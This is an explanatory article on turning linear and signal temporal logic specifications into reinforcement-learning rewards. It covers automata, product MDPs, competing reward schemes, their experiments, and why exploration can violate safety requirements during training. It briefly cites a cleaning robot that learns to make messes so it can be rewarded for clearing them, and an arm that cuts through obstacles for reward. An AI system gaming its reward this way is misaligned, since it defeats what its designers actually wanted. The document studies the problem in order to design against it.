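# Rewards derived from temporal-logic specifications, and why exploration can fail to meet safety specifications

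## Specifications, rewards and the guarantees in question

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating how a system must behave over time, such as what it must never do, what it must eventually do, and in what order. Amir Pnueli proposed one of them, linear temporal logic, in 1977 for checking computer programs, and engineers now write temporal-logic formulas for robots, traffic systems and medical devices. Such a formula is a specification, and each run of the system either satisfies or violates it.

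In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number after each one (the reward), and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Since at least 2014, researchers have turned temporal-logic formulas into reward functions, with the aim of making the behaviour that earns the highest reward also the behaviour most likely to satisfy the formula. Most of these methods replace only the hand-written reward and still use reinforcement learning to maximise the new one, so they are not alternatives to reinforcement learning.

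### States, actions and rewards

Most of this work describes the system as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. For a delivery robot, the state might be its position in a building. The action "forward" might move it one cell with probability 0.8 and, if its wheels slip, leave it where it is with probability 0.2. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. A run is the infinite sequence of states the system goes through.

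A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest policies use only the current state, but a temporal specification often needs one that also uses the history. Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, give the example of a robot that must visit region A before region B. Whether it should head for B depends on whether it has already visited A, which cannot be determined from its current position.

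In reinforcement learning, the standard measure of a policy is its expected return. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps adds about 0.35 to the return. Discounting keeps an endless sum finite and makes early rewards worth more than late ones.

Someone who knows the transition probabilities can compute a good policy without moving the robot. Reinforcement learning is for cases where nobody knows them, so the learner has to explore, which means trying actions to find out what they do. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) give the learner only two operations for interacting with the world. It can return the system to its starting state, and it can take one action and see which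 state follows. They call whatever provides these operations a simulator, and say it may be the real robot.

Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves that estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. Many versions choose actions by the "epsilon-greedy" rule, which usually takes the action with the highest estimate and otherwise takes a random one. Aksaray and colleagues restate the classical theorem that the estimates converge to the true values with probability 1 if the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, including any actions that damage the robot, and shrinks its step size at a suitable rate.

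### Formulas about time

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes runs using propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is at the charger". A labelling function connects the formula to the MDP by listing the propositions that are true in each state. Formulas combine propositions with "not", "and" and "or", and with operators that refer to time. "Next a" (X a) holds if a is true one step later. "a until b" (a U b) holds if b is true at some step and a is true at every step before that one. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) defines the two most common operators from "until", with "eventually a" (F a) meaning "true until a" and "always a" (G a) meaning that "not a" never happens.

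Some familiar control tasks need only one or two of these symbols. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) write keeping a pole balanced on a cart as G up, driving a car to a goal on a mountain as F goal, and swinging a pendulum up and then keeping it up as F G up.

The order of the operators matters. G F a means that at every moment, a is true then or later, so a is true infinitely often. F G a means that from some moment on, a is always true. If a stands for "the robot is at the charger", the formulas classify runs as follows:

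| Run | G a (always) | F a (eventually) | G F a (infinitely often) | F G a (eventually always) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the charger at every step | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| At the charger once, at step 5 | violated | satisfied | violated | violated |
| At the charger at every second step | violated | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
| Away for 100 steps, then at the charger for good | violated | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |

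Let a mean that the robot is at its charger. A robot that has to keep working needs the specification G F a, which requires it to keep returning to the charger. F a would allow it to charge once and later run out of power, and G a would require it to stay at the charger forever.

These formulas also differ in whether a finite run can confirm or refute them. A single step spent away from the charger refutes G a, but no finite number of steps at the charger confirms it. One visit to the charger confirms F a, but no finite wait refutes it. No finite run can confirm or refute G F a. A safety specification states that something bad never happens, so, as with G a, a finite run can violate it but cannot confirm it. A fixed-horizon formula can be decided after a fixed number of steps. For example, a ∧ X a, which means "a is true now and at the next step", can be decided after two steps. Yang and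 colleagues prove that only fixed-horizon formulas allow a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee in every environment. Such a guarantee promises a nearly optimal policy, with high probability, after a number of samples fixed in advance.

Many physical requirements involve quantities and deadlines, which LTL can express only after someone has converted them into propositions and time steps. Signal temporal logic, or STL, works on real-valued signals. Its basic statements are inequalities, such as gap ≥ 6 in *Synchronous Observers Revisited for Runtime Verification of Lustre Using STL* (2026), and its operators carry time intervals. G[0,10] (gap ≥ 6) therefore means that the gap stays at 6 or more from time 0 to time 10. Maler and Ničković, who introduced the logic, use it to require that a signal in an electronic circuit always stay below 6 in absolute value, and that within 600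 time units of a trigger it fall below 1 and remain there for at least 300.

If all the intervals in an STL formula are finite, a finite stretch of signal is enough to determine whether the formula holds. Aksaray and colleagues give the example of a robot that must visit regions A and B "every 3 minutes" in a ten-minute mission, which is written as G[0,7] (F[0,3] A ∧ F[0,3] B). The outer interval stops at 7 because the last three-minute window runs from minute 7 to minute 10. A robot that fails to reach B in the first three minutes has violated the formula, whatever it does afterwards. STL also assigns each run a robustness, a number whose sign shows whether the run satisfies the formula and whose size shows by what margin.

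### From a run to a policy

A run either satisfies a formula or doesn't, but in an uncertain world one policy can produce many different runs. A policy is therefore usually measured by its satisfaction probability, the probability that a run it produces satisfies the specification. *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for learning from LTL formulas, writes this probability as an expectation, the average over the policy's runs when each run counts as 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. The best policy is the one with the highest average.

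Written like this, satisfaction probability looks much like expected return, but a return is a sum of numbers that arrive step by step, whereas the 1 or 0 depends on the whole run. Aksaray and colleagues point out that Q-learning cannot use such a value directly, because the learner gets no immediate reward after an action. The designer has to convert the value for the whole run into rewards for individual steps, which can introduce errors. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one such error for rewards that measure margins, where a policy that usually satisfies the formula by a wide margin but sometimes violates it can score higher than a policy that always satisfies it narrowly.

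### Why anyone wanted rewards from formulas

Designers usually set a reinforcement learning task by writing the reward by hand, but behaviour that nobody wanted can maximise that reward. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) starts from this problem and repeats an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) about a robot learning to clean an office. If the robot is rewarded only for picking up rubbish, it may learn to make a mess and then clear it away. The learning algorithm works correctly here, but the reward is wrong because it counts pick-ups, while the designer wanted a clean office.

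A hand-written reward can favor behavior that violates the specification. In one that Li and colleagues used for comparison, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target while avoiding two obstacles. It received 5 at each step near the target, −2 at each step inside an obstacle and 0 elsewhere. A short cut that spends two steps inside an obstacle therefore loses 4, but gains 5 if it brings the arm to the target one step earlier. A designer could raise the penalty, but would have to guess how large to make it. The formula that Li and colleagues wrote for the same task requires the arm to eventually reach the target and stay there, and never to enter either obstacle, so a run that takes the short cut violates it however much time the arm saves.

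Li and colleagues then taught Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot, to put a slice of bread in a toaster. The hand-written reward had coefficients for closeness to the slot, distance from the toaster's body and gripper position, which they tuned by hand before reporting the best result. The policy learned from this reward never timed the gripper correctly, while the policy learned from the formula succeeded in all ten test trials. This is modest evidence, because it comes from ten trials on one robot and a comparison with one other reward. The reward derived from the formula also needed some hand-tuning, because Li and colleagues had to rescale parts of it so that no one part of the task dominated the rest.

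Alur and colleagues give further reasons to begin with a formula. People find it more natural to state a requirement on the whole behaviour, such as visiting targets in a certain order, than to assign a reward to each transition. Testers can also check the finished policy against the formula, independently of the reward used in training. And a learning algorithm can use the formula's structure to break the task into parts before training starts, whereas it gets information about an ordinary reward only by receiving it.

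### Three choices that one phrase runs together

The phrase "alternative to reinforcement learning" mixes up three decisions, and a designer can make each of them separately.

A person can write the reward, or an algorithm can derive it from a temporal-logic formula. A derived reward is useful only so far as a policy that maximises it also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. Alur and colleagues add a condition that makes this hard to achieve. The learner does not know the transition probabilities, so the translation from formula to reward has to work for all possible values of them.

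If a model of the MDP's transitions is available, an algorithm can compute a policy from the model and the formula, without trial and error in the environment. Computer scientists call this reactive synthesis. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) divide work on STL into methods that solve an optimisation problem over a known model, often again at every time step, and methods that learn from interaction, usually with robustness as the reward. They choose learning because many modern systems have no accurate model. Only the methods that compute a policy from a model are full alternatives to reinforcement learning, and what they prove about a policy holds for the real system only if the model is accurate.

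The designer also has to decide whether only the finished policy must be safe or whether the system must be safe throughout training as well. Deriving the reward from a specification does not settle this. In the toaster experiment, the formula required that the robot never hit the table or the toaster. During training, Li and colleagues removed the toaster and let the arm pass through the space where it had stood, but gave a negative reward for doing so. The table stayed, and a collision with it ended the attempt and started a new one. They found that obstacles the arm could enter made learning easier. This arrangement was sensible for the experiment, but it shows that a learner can maximise a reward derived from a "never" requirement and still violate that requirement during training. If training takes place on a real robot and nobody can remove the obstacle, each such violation is a physical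 collision.

These choices can be combined freely. Li and colleagues derived the reward from a specification, found the policy by exploration and required safety only after training. Another designer could write the reward by hand and add a shield, which blocks dangerous actions while the robot learns and is computed from a specification and a model. Reactive synthesis needs neither a reward nor training runs.

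### A robot with two routes

A very small MDP is enough to show where these choices lead. A robot stands at a starting point. It must reach a goal and never enter a pit, which in LTL is F goal ∧ G ¬pit. It has two actions:

- The fast route takes one step. It ends at the goal with probability 0.9 and in the pit with probability 0.1.
- On the slow route each step reaches the goal with probability 0.05 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. The pit is not on this route.

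The goal and the pit are both permanent: once the robot is in either, it stays there.

A policy that takes the fast route has a satisfaction probability of 0.9. Under a policy that always takes the slow route, the probability that the robot is still at the start after n steps is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 0.36 after 20 steps and 0.006 after 100, and approaches zero. The slow route's satisfaction probability is therefore 1, although the robot needs 20 steps on average. A run in which the robot stays at the start forever would violate F goal, but it has probability zero.

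Policies that mix the routes have satisfaction probabilities between those of the two routes. A robot that tries the slow route for 20 steps and switches to the fast one if it is still waiting ends in the pit with probability 0.36 × 0.1, so its satisfaction probability is about 0.96. Any policy with a positive chance of taking the fast route has a satisfaction probability below 1, so the best policy for this specification is to take only the slow route.

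A learner that maximises a discounted reward may still choose the fast route, because the reward for reaching the goal is worth less the later it arrives. A robot that starts without the transition probabilities also has no information that the pit lies on the fast route. To learn this by exploration, it has to take that route until a run ends in the pit.

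## Turning a linear temporal logic formula into a reward

Q-learning needs a number after every action, but F goal ∧ G ¬pit, the specification of the robot with two routes, is true or false of a whole infinite run. Most methods for LTL bridge this gap in five steps:

1. A person writes the requirement as an LTL formula.
2. A program translates the formula into an automaton, a finite-state machine that keeps track of what the run has achieved and violated so far.
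3. The program pairs each state of the environment with each state of the automaton, and the learner treats these pairs as its states.
4. The designer attaches a reward to certain states of the automaton.
5. An off-the-shelf reinforcement learning algorithm learns a policy on the pairs.

Only the last step is reinforcement learning, and that step requires exploration. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) still describes this use of an automaton as the standard approach.

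### An automaton for "reach the goal, never the pit"

At each step, an automaton changes state according to the propositions that are true at that step. For F goal ∧ G ¬pit it needs three states:

- **Waiting** is the starting state. The automaton stays there while the robot is at neither the goal nor the pit.
- **Goal reached** follows when the robot arrives at the goal. The automaton then stays there unless the robot enters the pit.
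- **Violated** follows from either of the other states when the robot enters the pit. The automaton never leaves it.

A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite run if the run visits an accepting state infinitely often. Here "goal reached" is the only accepting state. Requiring only one visit would be too weak, because in another building a robot might reach the goal and later fall into the pit. The automaton rejects such a run because it visits "goal reached" only finitely often, and it also rejects a run in which the robot waits forever without reaching the goal.

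The paired states form the product MDP. Suppose the robot takes action a in environment state s while the automaton is in state q. The product moves to (s′, q′) with the environment's probability of going from s to s′ if the labels of s′ take the automaton from q to q′. All other moves have probability 0. The two-route robot has nine pairs, but only three can occur: (start, waiting), (goal, goal reached) and (pit, violated).

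The learner can use the product without knowing the transition probabilities, but it needs the labels. It takes an action, observes the next environment state, looks up the labels and works out the automaton's move. Q-learning then runs as usual, with one estimate for each combination of environment state, automaton state and action. For systems without a labelling function, *Toward Assured Autonomy with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, 2024) discusses learning one from raw state information.

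### A task that needs memory

The automaton state matters more when the right action depends on the past. Take a corridor of three cells, with a at the left end, b at the right end and an empty cell in the middle. The specification G F a ∧ G F b requires the robot to visit both ends infinitely often. A deterministic policy that uses only the robot's position always makes the same choice in the middle, so it keeps returning to one end and never visits the other. (A robot that tossed a coin in the middle would visit both ends infinitely often with probability 1, but with many wasted trips.)

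An automaton for this formula also has three states. In "seeking a", it waits for a visit to a and then moves to "seeking b". There it waits for a visit to b and then moves to "round complete", the accepting state. At the next step it starts again. The automaton reaches "round complete" infinitely often exactly when the run visits both ends infinitely often.

In the product MDP, the middle of the corridor becomes several states, so the robot can learn to go left in (middle, seeking a) and right in (middle, seeking b). The automaton supplies the memory that the policy itself lacks, so the robot has to run the automaton alongside the learned policy.

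### Why the automaton leaves some choices to the learner

Both automata so far are deterministic, meaning the labels determine every move. However, deterministic Büchi automata cannot express every LTL formula. The standard example is F G a ("eventually always a"). If a deterministic Büchi automaton accepted exactly the runs that satisfy this formula, we could feed it steps where a is true until it visited an accepting state. It would have to visit one eventually, because a run that continued this way forever would satisfy the formula. We could then insert one step where a is false and repeat the procedure forever. The automaton would accept the resulting run because it visits accepting states infinitely often, but the run violates the formula because a is false infinitely often.

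A nondeterministic automaton, which allows several moves on the same labels, can express F G a. It accepts a run if at least one sequence of permitted moves visits accepting states infinitely often. This works for a program that checks a complete description of a run, but a controller must choose each move during the run. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) point out in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that in general no controller can make these choices optimally, because that requires knowing future events.

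A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) has an initial part without accepting states and a final part that contains all the accepting states. Once the automaton enters the final part, it stays there, and the labels determine every later move. In the version that most of this work uses, the only nondeterministic choices are ε-transitions, which jump from the initial part to the final part without reading a label. *PlatoLTL* (2026) explains that LDBAs are popular because they are almost deterministic, which suits them to MDPs, and can still represent any LTL formula.

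For F G charger, the initial part can be a single state, "not committed". A jump leads to the accepting state, "committed", where the automaton stays while the robot is at the charger. If the robot leaves, the automaton moves to "failed" and stays there. Taking the jump therefore means guessing that the robot will never leave the charger again.

The learner decides when to make this jump. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adds one action to the product MDP for each possible jump. Such an ε-action changes the automaton state but does not move the robot. If the learner jumps too early, it cannot undo the jump during that run, but it can choose differently in the next training run. Jumping late does not stop a run from satisfying the formula, because only the infinite remainder of the run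 counts. But if a robot parks at its charger forever and never jumps, the automaton does not accept its run, even though the run satisfies the formula.

The product can therefore understate how well a policy does. Hahn and colleagues cite a theorem showing that this is harmless for suitably built automata, because every run the product accepts satisfies the formula, and the highest achievable probability of acceptance equals the highest achievable probability of satisfying the formula. Not every LDBA has this property. In *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019) warn that some translation algorithms produce LDBAs unfit for calculating satisfaction probabilities.

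LDBAs can also leave the learner fewer pairs to explore, because they can have fewer states than deterministic Rabin automata, the older alternative. A Rabin automaton's size can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. The LDBA grows only exponentially for formulas with no "until" inside an "always", and for other formulas the two are nearly the same size. *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that photographs targets and uploads the pictures, for which the Rabin automaton has 11 states and the LDBA has 5.

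### How rewards from Rabin automata went wrong

Rabin automata are deterministic and can express every LTL formula, but their acceptance condition is awkward to turn into a reward. This, more than their size, was the main reason for leaving them. A Rabin automaton has one or more pairs (B, G) of sets of transitions. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the transitions in B occur only finitely often and some transition in G occurs infinitely often.

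In 2014, Sadigh and colleagues built a separate reward function from each pair. Each function penalizes transitions in B, gives a positive reward for transitions in G, and gives 0 for all others. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then one of these reward functions leads to such a policy, provided the penalty is large enough and the discount factor is close enough to 1.

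Hahn and colleagues refute the claim with a grid of four cells. The robot starts in one corner, the diagonally opposite corner b is forbidden, and the two remaining cells are g₀ and g₁. The specification (F G g₀ ∨ F G g₁) ∧ G ¬b requires the robot to settle in either g₀ or g₁ and never to enter b. The action "rest" keeps the robot in place, and "go" moves it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p.

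The robot can satisfy this specification with certainty by going once and then resting, since its first move always ends in g₀ or g₁. But the automaton has separate pairs for settling in g₀ and settling in g₁, and each reward function covers only one pair. A learner with the reward for g₀ gains nothing by resting in g₁, so if it lands there it moves on and may enter the forbidden cell. Its best chance of settling in g₀ is 1/(2 − p), and the best chance of settling in g₁ for a learner with that reward is 1/(1 + p). For p = 0.5 both are 2/3, compared with 1 for going once and then resting. No penalty or discount factor fixes this, because the designer would still have to choose between g₀ and g₁ before the robot's first move.

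### Three ways to reward acceptance

A Büchi automaton has no pairs to choose between, but the designer still has to decide how much reward to give for a visit to an accepting state. The formula requires infinitely many visits, at any frequency. Hahn and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two policies. The first always makes an accepting transition every ten steps. With probability 0.5, the second makes one at every step; otherwise it never makes any. The first policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.5, so a good reward should favour the first.

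**A fixed reward.** Hasanbeig and colleagues pay the same positive amount r for acceptance. Their automata can have several accepting sets, all of which the run must visit infinitely often, and the reward rule keeps a list of the sets still to be visited:

R = r if the automaton enters a set on the list, and R = 0 otherwise.

A set leaves the list after a visit and returns once the run has visited all the others. In the corridor, with one set for a and one for b, the robot earns r at a and then nothing more at a until it has been to b. This stops it from collecting rewards by staying at one end.

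With a single accepting set, though, the rule gives a reward for every visit, so the total depends on how often visits occur. If r = 1 and each run lasts 1,000 steps, the careful policy receives a total reward of 100 and the gambling policy receives 500 on average. Hasanbeig and colleagues state as a theorem that the policy with the highest expected reward also has the highest satisfaction probability. In response to criticism from Hahn and colleagues, they reply that their algorithm learns in separate episodes and allows a discount factor of 1. The totals of 100 and 500 already assume both, so this reply does not resolve the problem in the example.

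**A rewarded ending.** Hahn and colleagues add one extra state, a sink that the run never leaves. At every accepting transition, the run moves to the sink with probability 1 − ζ and carries on normally with probability ζ, a number slightly below 1. The reward is

R = 1 in the sink, and R = 0 everywhere else.

They measure a policy by its average reward per step over an endless run, which here equals the policy's probability of reaching the sink. The sink exists only in the learning program, so ending a run there has no effect on the robot.

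A run that keeps making accepting transitions has a chance of reaching the sink at each one, so it gets there with probability 1, however far apart the transitions are. The careful policy therefore scores 1 and the gambling policy 0.5, the same as their satisfaction probabilities. Errors come only from runs that make some accepting transitions and then stop. With ζ = 0.99, a run that makes 20 accepting transitions before a dead end still reaches the sink with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 0.18. In general, the score exceeds the true probability by at most (1 − ζ) times the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles into its long-term behaviour. Hahn and colleagues prove that above some threshold for ζ, every policy with the highest score also has the highest satisfaction probability. If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, any ζ between 0 and 1 works.

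Their own test shows that a learner with limited data may not achieve the result in this theorem. They built an MDP with 41 states and a single decision between two chains. One chain has accepting transitions all the way along but ends in a trap, and the other has none until it reaches a region where the run accepts forever. Although every ζ separates the two in theory, at low values the learner reached the sink so often on the first chain that it rated the chains as equally good after 20,000 episodes. The policy it returned chose between them at random and had a satisfaction probability of 0.5. The learner picked the right chain only at higher values of ζ.

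**Two discount factors.** Bozkurt and colleagues object that Q-learning may fail to find the right values when nothing discounts the future. Consider a loop of states that never leads to a reward. Without discounting, the value of each state in the loop should equal the value of the next one. Estimates of 1 for all of them meet this condition as well as estimates of 0 do, so a learner that starts with estimates of 1 never corrects them. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore do without the sink and use a discount factor γ_B in accepting states and another, γ, everywhere else:

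- In an accepting state, the reward is 1 − γ_B and the discount factor is γ_B.
- In any other state, the reward is 0 and the discount factor is γ.

The return is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by the discount factors of all the earlier states. A run that is always in an accepting state has a return of (1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …), which equals 1. A run that visits accepting states b times and then never again has a return of at most 1 − γ_B^b, so γ_B plays the same role as ζ in the scheme with the sink. The other factor, γ, has to be much closer to 1 than γ_B is, so that the time between visits reduces the return only slightly. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that if both factors approach 1 and (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) approaches 0, the expected return of every policy approaches its satisfaction probability.

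In their experiments they set γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999. With these values, the three schemes rate the two example policies as follows, counting from an accepting step:

| Reward scheme | Careful policy | Gambling policy |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction probability, for comparison | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fixed reward of 1, over 1,000 steps | 100 | 500 |
| Rewarded sink, any ζ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two discount factors | 0.99 | 0.5 |

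For the robot at the start of its two routes, the same pair of discount factors gives the slow route a value of 0.9998 and the fast route 0.89999, very close to the true probabilities of 1 and 0.9. With γ = 0.99, the values would be 0.83 and 0.89, and the learner would choose the fast route. The guarantee therefore holds only if γ is high enough, and how high it must be depends on transition probabilities that the learner does not know.

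### Reward machines

An automaton with rewards attached resembles a reward machine, a more general device that Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that changes state according to the labels and outputs a reward that depends on its state, so the reward can reflect earlier events. For "fetch the coffee, then bring it to the office", the machine moves to a second state when the robot picks up the coffee and outputs a reward of 1 only if the robot reaches the office while the machine is in that state. The learner again works on pairs of an environment state and a machine state.

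A designer can write a reward machine directly or, as Camacho and colleagues showed in 2019, derive one from an LTL formula over finite runs. Formulas about infinite runs are harder. Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, call reward machines strictly less expressive than LTL, because an LDBA can describe properties that only an infinite path satisfies. A reward machine can give a reward of 1 for every visit to *a*, but "infinitely often" is a condition on the entire run, and no single reward represents it. Methods for full LTL therefore add something to the basic machine, such as ε-actions, a sink or a second discount factor. Reward machines can, however, express graded preferences, such as a reward of 5 for one delivery and 1 for another, whereas a formula only separates runs that satisfy it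 from runs that do not.

### Experiments on small grids

Bozkurt and colleagues tested their two discount factors on a simulated robot in a grid of 20 cells. The robot moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. In the first task, it has to settle in a cell labelled a or b and never enter a cell labelled c. The automaton has 4 states, so its product with the grid has 80. As with the fast and slow routes, the shorter path is riskier, because it passes a place where the robot enters an unsafe cell with probability 0.2. After 100,000 training episodes of 100 steps, the learned policy took a longer route that reaches a safe cell with probability 1.

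The second task, set in a nursery, requires the robot to keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger, avoid a danger zone, and fetch an adult if it has woken the baby. The formula has six clauses, one of which forbids the robot from disturbing the adult while the baby is asleep. Its automaton has 47 states and the product has 940. The learned policy followed the intended routine, returning to the charger when the baby slept and taking the shortest path to the adult when the baby was awake. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, so 100,000 episodes take as many as 100 million steps, or more than 100,000 for each state of the product. A simulator can run that many, but a physical robot taking one step per second would need about three years.

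These experiments show that the method can find the right policy in small environments, but not that it learns faster than other methods, because Bozkurt and colleagues did not compare it with any. Hahn and colleagues ran experiments with a similar aim on 21 small models, the largest of which had 122 environment states. In every case, a model checker with full access to the transition probabilities confirmed the maximum satisfaction probability that the learner had computed.

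Hasanbeig and colleagues tested a robot that had to travel forever between a target and a user in a ten-by-ten grid without hitting an obstacle. When its movements were reliable, the learned policy satisfied the formula with probability 1. When one movement in five was random, every trip carried some risk of a collision, so a collision was certain over infinitely many trips. Every policy therefore had a satisfaction probability of 0, even those that crashed far less often than others. The learner still returned a policy, which Hasanbeig and colleagues describe as the closest to satisfaction because its runs visit more of the accepting sets.

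Shao and Kwiatkowska ran the comparison that the earlier work lacked. Their reward scheme extends that of Bozkurt and colleagues with a counter of the accepting states visited so far. The reward for acceptance starts small and grows with the counter up to a limit U, so a few early visits on the way to a dead end earn little. They also use counterfactual imagining, in which the learner updates its estimates after each real step for every state the automaton could have been in. Because the automaton is known, the learner can compute these moves without taking another step in the environment.

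They compared three variants of their method (the counter, counterfactual imagining, and both together) with the schemes of Hasanbeig, Hahn, Bozkurt and their colleagues. They ran every experiment 100 times and used the model checker PRISM to calculate the exact probability that each learned policy satisfied the formula. Earlier studies had often judged policies by the reward they collected or by inspecting the learned values, both of which can hide a mismatch between reward and satisfaction.

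- **Probabilistic gate.** Several accepting states are easy to find but lead to a dead end, and the best path runs through a gate that opens at random. The combined variant learned fastest. The schemes of Hahn and Bozkurt converged more slowly, and the fixed reward of Hasanbeig and colleagues failed to converge to the best policy.
- **Frozen lake.** On an eight-by-eight grid of ice, the robot moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. It has to keep returning to one of two camps and never fall into a hole. The two variants with counterfactual imagining found the best policy after about 150,000 steps, while the three earlier schemes had barely begun to converge after 1.2 million.
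- **Office.** The robot patrols a corridor, or else writes letters and then goes back and forth between tea and its desk, without hitting obstacles. The combined variant found the best policy in 27.5 seconds of computing time, compared with 70.2 seconds for counterfactual imagining alone and 96.8 for the counter alone.

The fixed reward's failure at the gate fits the arithmetic of the careful and gambling policies, and Shao and Kwiatkowska attribute it to the scheme's lack of an optimality guarantee. The differences in speed are weaker evidence about the reward schemes, because much of the gain on the frozen lake came from counterfactual imagining, which a designer could add to any of the earlier schemes. The results also depend on the settings. When Shao and Kwiatkowska raised U from 0.1 to 0.5, or lowered γ from 0.99 to 0.9, their own method no longer found the best policy at the gate.

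### Larger tasks and unfamiliar formulas

A Q-learning table needs an entry for every combination of environment state, automaton state and action, so it soon becomes too large, and it cannot hold continuous quantities such as a drone's position. Neural networks can estimate the values instead. Hasanbeig and colleagues combined them with LDBAs, and their case studies included Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the DQN system had failed to score any points. Bozkurt later applied rewards derived from LTL to continuous environments, long-horizon navigation and a robotic arm that must repeatedly reach certain balls while avoiding another that an adversary controls.

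The guarantees do not carry over to these tasks because the proofs for the rewarded sink and the two discount factors assume a finite product MDP. Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening say that theoretical guarantees are not possible in general for continuous state spaces. In those spaces, they rely on experiments to show that their algorithm finds policies that satisfy the formula.

Rewards for acceptance alone can be very rare, so some newer methods also reward progress through the automaton. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* lists several, including Cycle Experience Replay and Automaton Constrained Q-Learning, and notes their common limitation, that the learner needs access to the automaton's structure.

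In all the experiments on small grids, a new formula requires a new automaton and a new round of training. Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 instead tries to train one policy on many formulas so that it can follow others it was not trained on, which is called zero-shot generalisation. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) takes a sequence of subgoals from the Büchi automaton of the new formula, and *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) uses a neural network that encodes the structure of the formula and takes future subgoals into account. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) also builds on LDBAs with ε-transitions. Such a policy needs no further training for a new formula, but the convergence proofs cover only a learner that trains on the product for the formula in question. To find the probability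 that the policy satisfies a new formula, one has to measure it in test runs or, if a model of the environment is available, calculate it with a model checker.

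## Turning a signal temporal logic formula into a reward

A run either satisfies an LTL formula or doesn't, and the designer needs an automaton to turn that result into rewards for individual steps. STL also assigns each run a number, called its robustness, so many researchers have used it directly as the reward. But robustness is difficult to learn from, and a policy with high average robustness can still violate the formula often.

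### How to calculate robustness

The calculation starts from the inequalities in the formula and works outwards:

| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| f ≥ 0 | the value of f at that time |
| not φ | the robustness of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two values |
| always φ, within an interval | the smallest value of φ in the interval |
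| eventually φ, within an interval | the largest value of φ in the interval |

For "φ until ψ", each time at which ψ could occur has a score, which is the smaller of the robustness of ψ at that time and the lowest robustness of φ before it. The robustness of the whole formula is the largest of these scores.

Suppose a robot must always stay at least 1 metre from an obstacle, and its distances at four successive steps are 3, 2, 0.5 and 2 metres. Subtracting the required 1 metre gives margins of 2, 1, −0.5 and 1. "Always" takes the smallest margin, so the robustness is −0.5, which means the robot violated the formula by coming half a metre too close. If the formula only required the robot to be at least a metre away at some step, the robustness would be the largest margin, 2. If the original formula also required the robot to reach a goal, and the robot did so with a margin of 0.8, "and" would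 take the smaller of −0.5 and 0.8, so the robustness would still be −0.5.

A positive robustness also measures how much disturbance a signal can tolerate. Aksaray and colleagues calculate a robustness of 0.35 for one signal that visits regions A and B every three minutes, so the signal would still satisfy the formula if every position were off by up to 0.35. A signal that misses B in the first three minutes has a robustness of −1. When the robustness is exactly 0, whether the signal satisfies the formula depends on whether the inequality is strict.

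### Why robustness is awkward as a reward

Robustness is a property of the whole run. After two steps in the obstacle example, the margins are 2 and 1, so the final robustness can be anything up to 1. After the third step, it can be at most −0.5, whatever the robot does later. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, handle unfinished runs by calculating an interval that must contain the final value. They find the interval informative for formulas with short horizons, but for a formula that covers a whole episode, it gives little information until the end.

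Only the worst moment affects the robustness of an "always" formula. If the first distance had been 300 metres instead of 3, the robustness would still be −0.5. A learner that receives only this number cannot tell which of its other actions were good. Rewarding the robot with its margin at every step instead would change the objective. The four margins in the original run add up to 3.5, even though that run violates the formula. A run with a margin of 0.1 at every step satisfies the formula, but its total reward is only 0.4.

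Li and colleagues consider the minimum useful because it directs learning to whichever part of the task currently has the smallest margin. This works only if the margins have comparable units. In their toaster experiment, the gripper's position ranged from 0 to 100 while the other margins were distances, so they had to rescale the gripper's margins.

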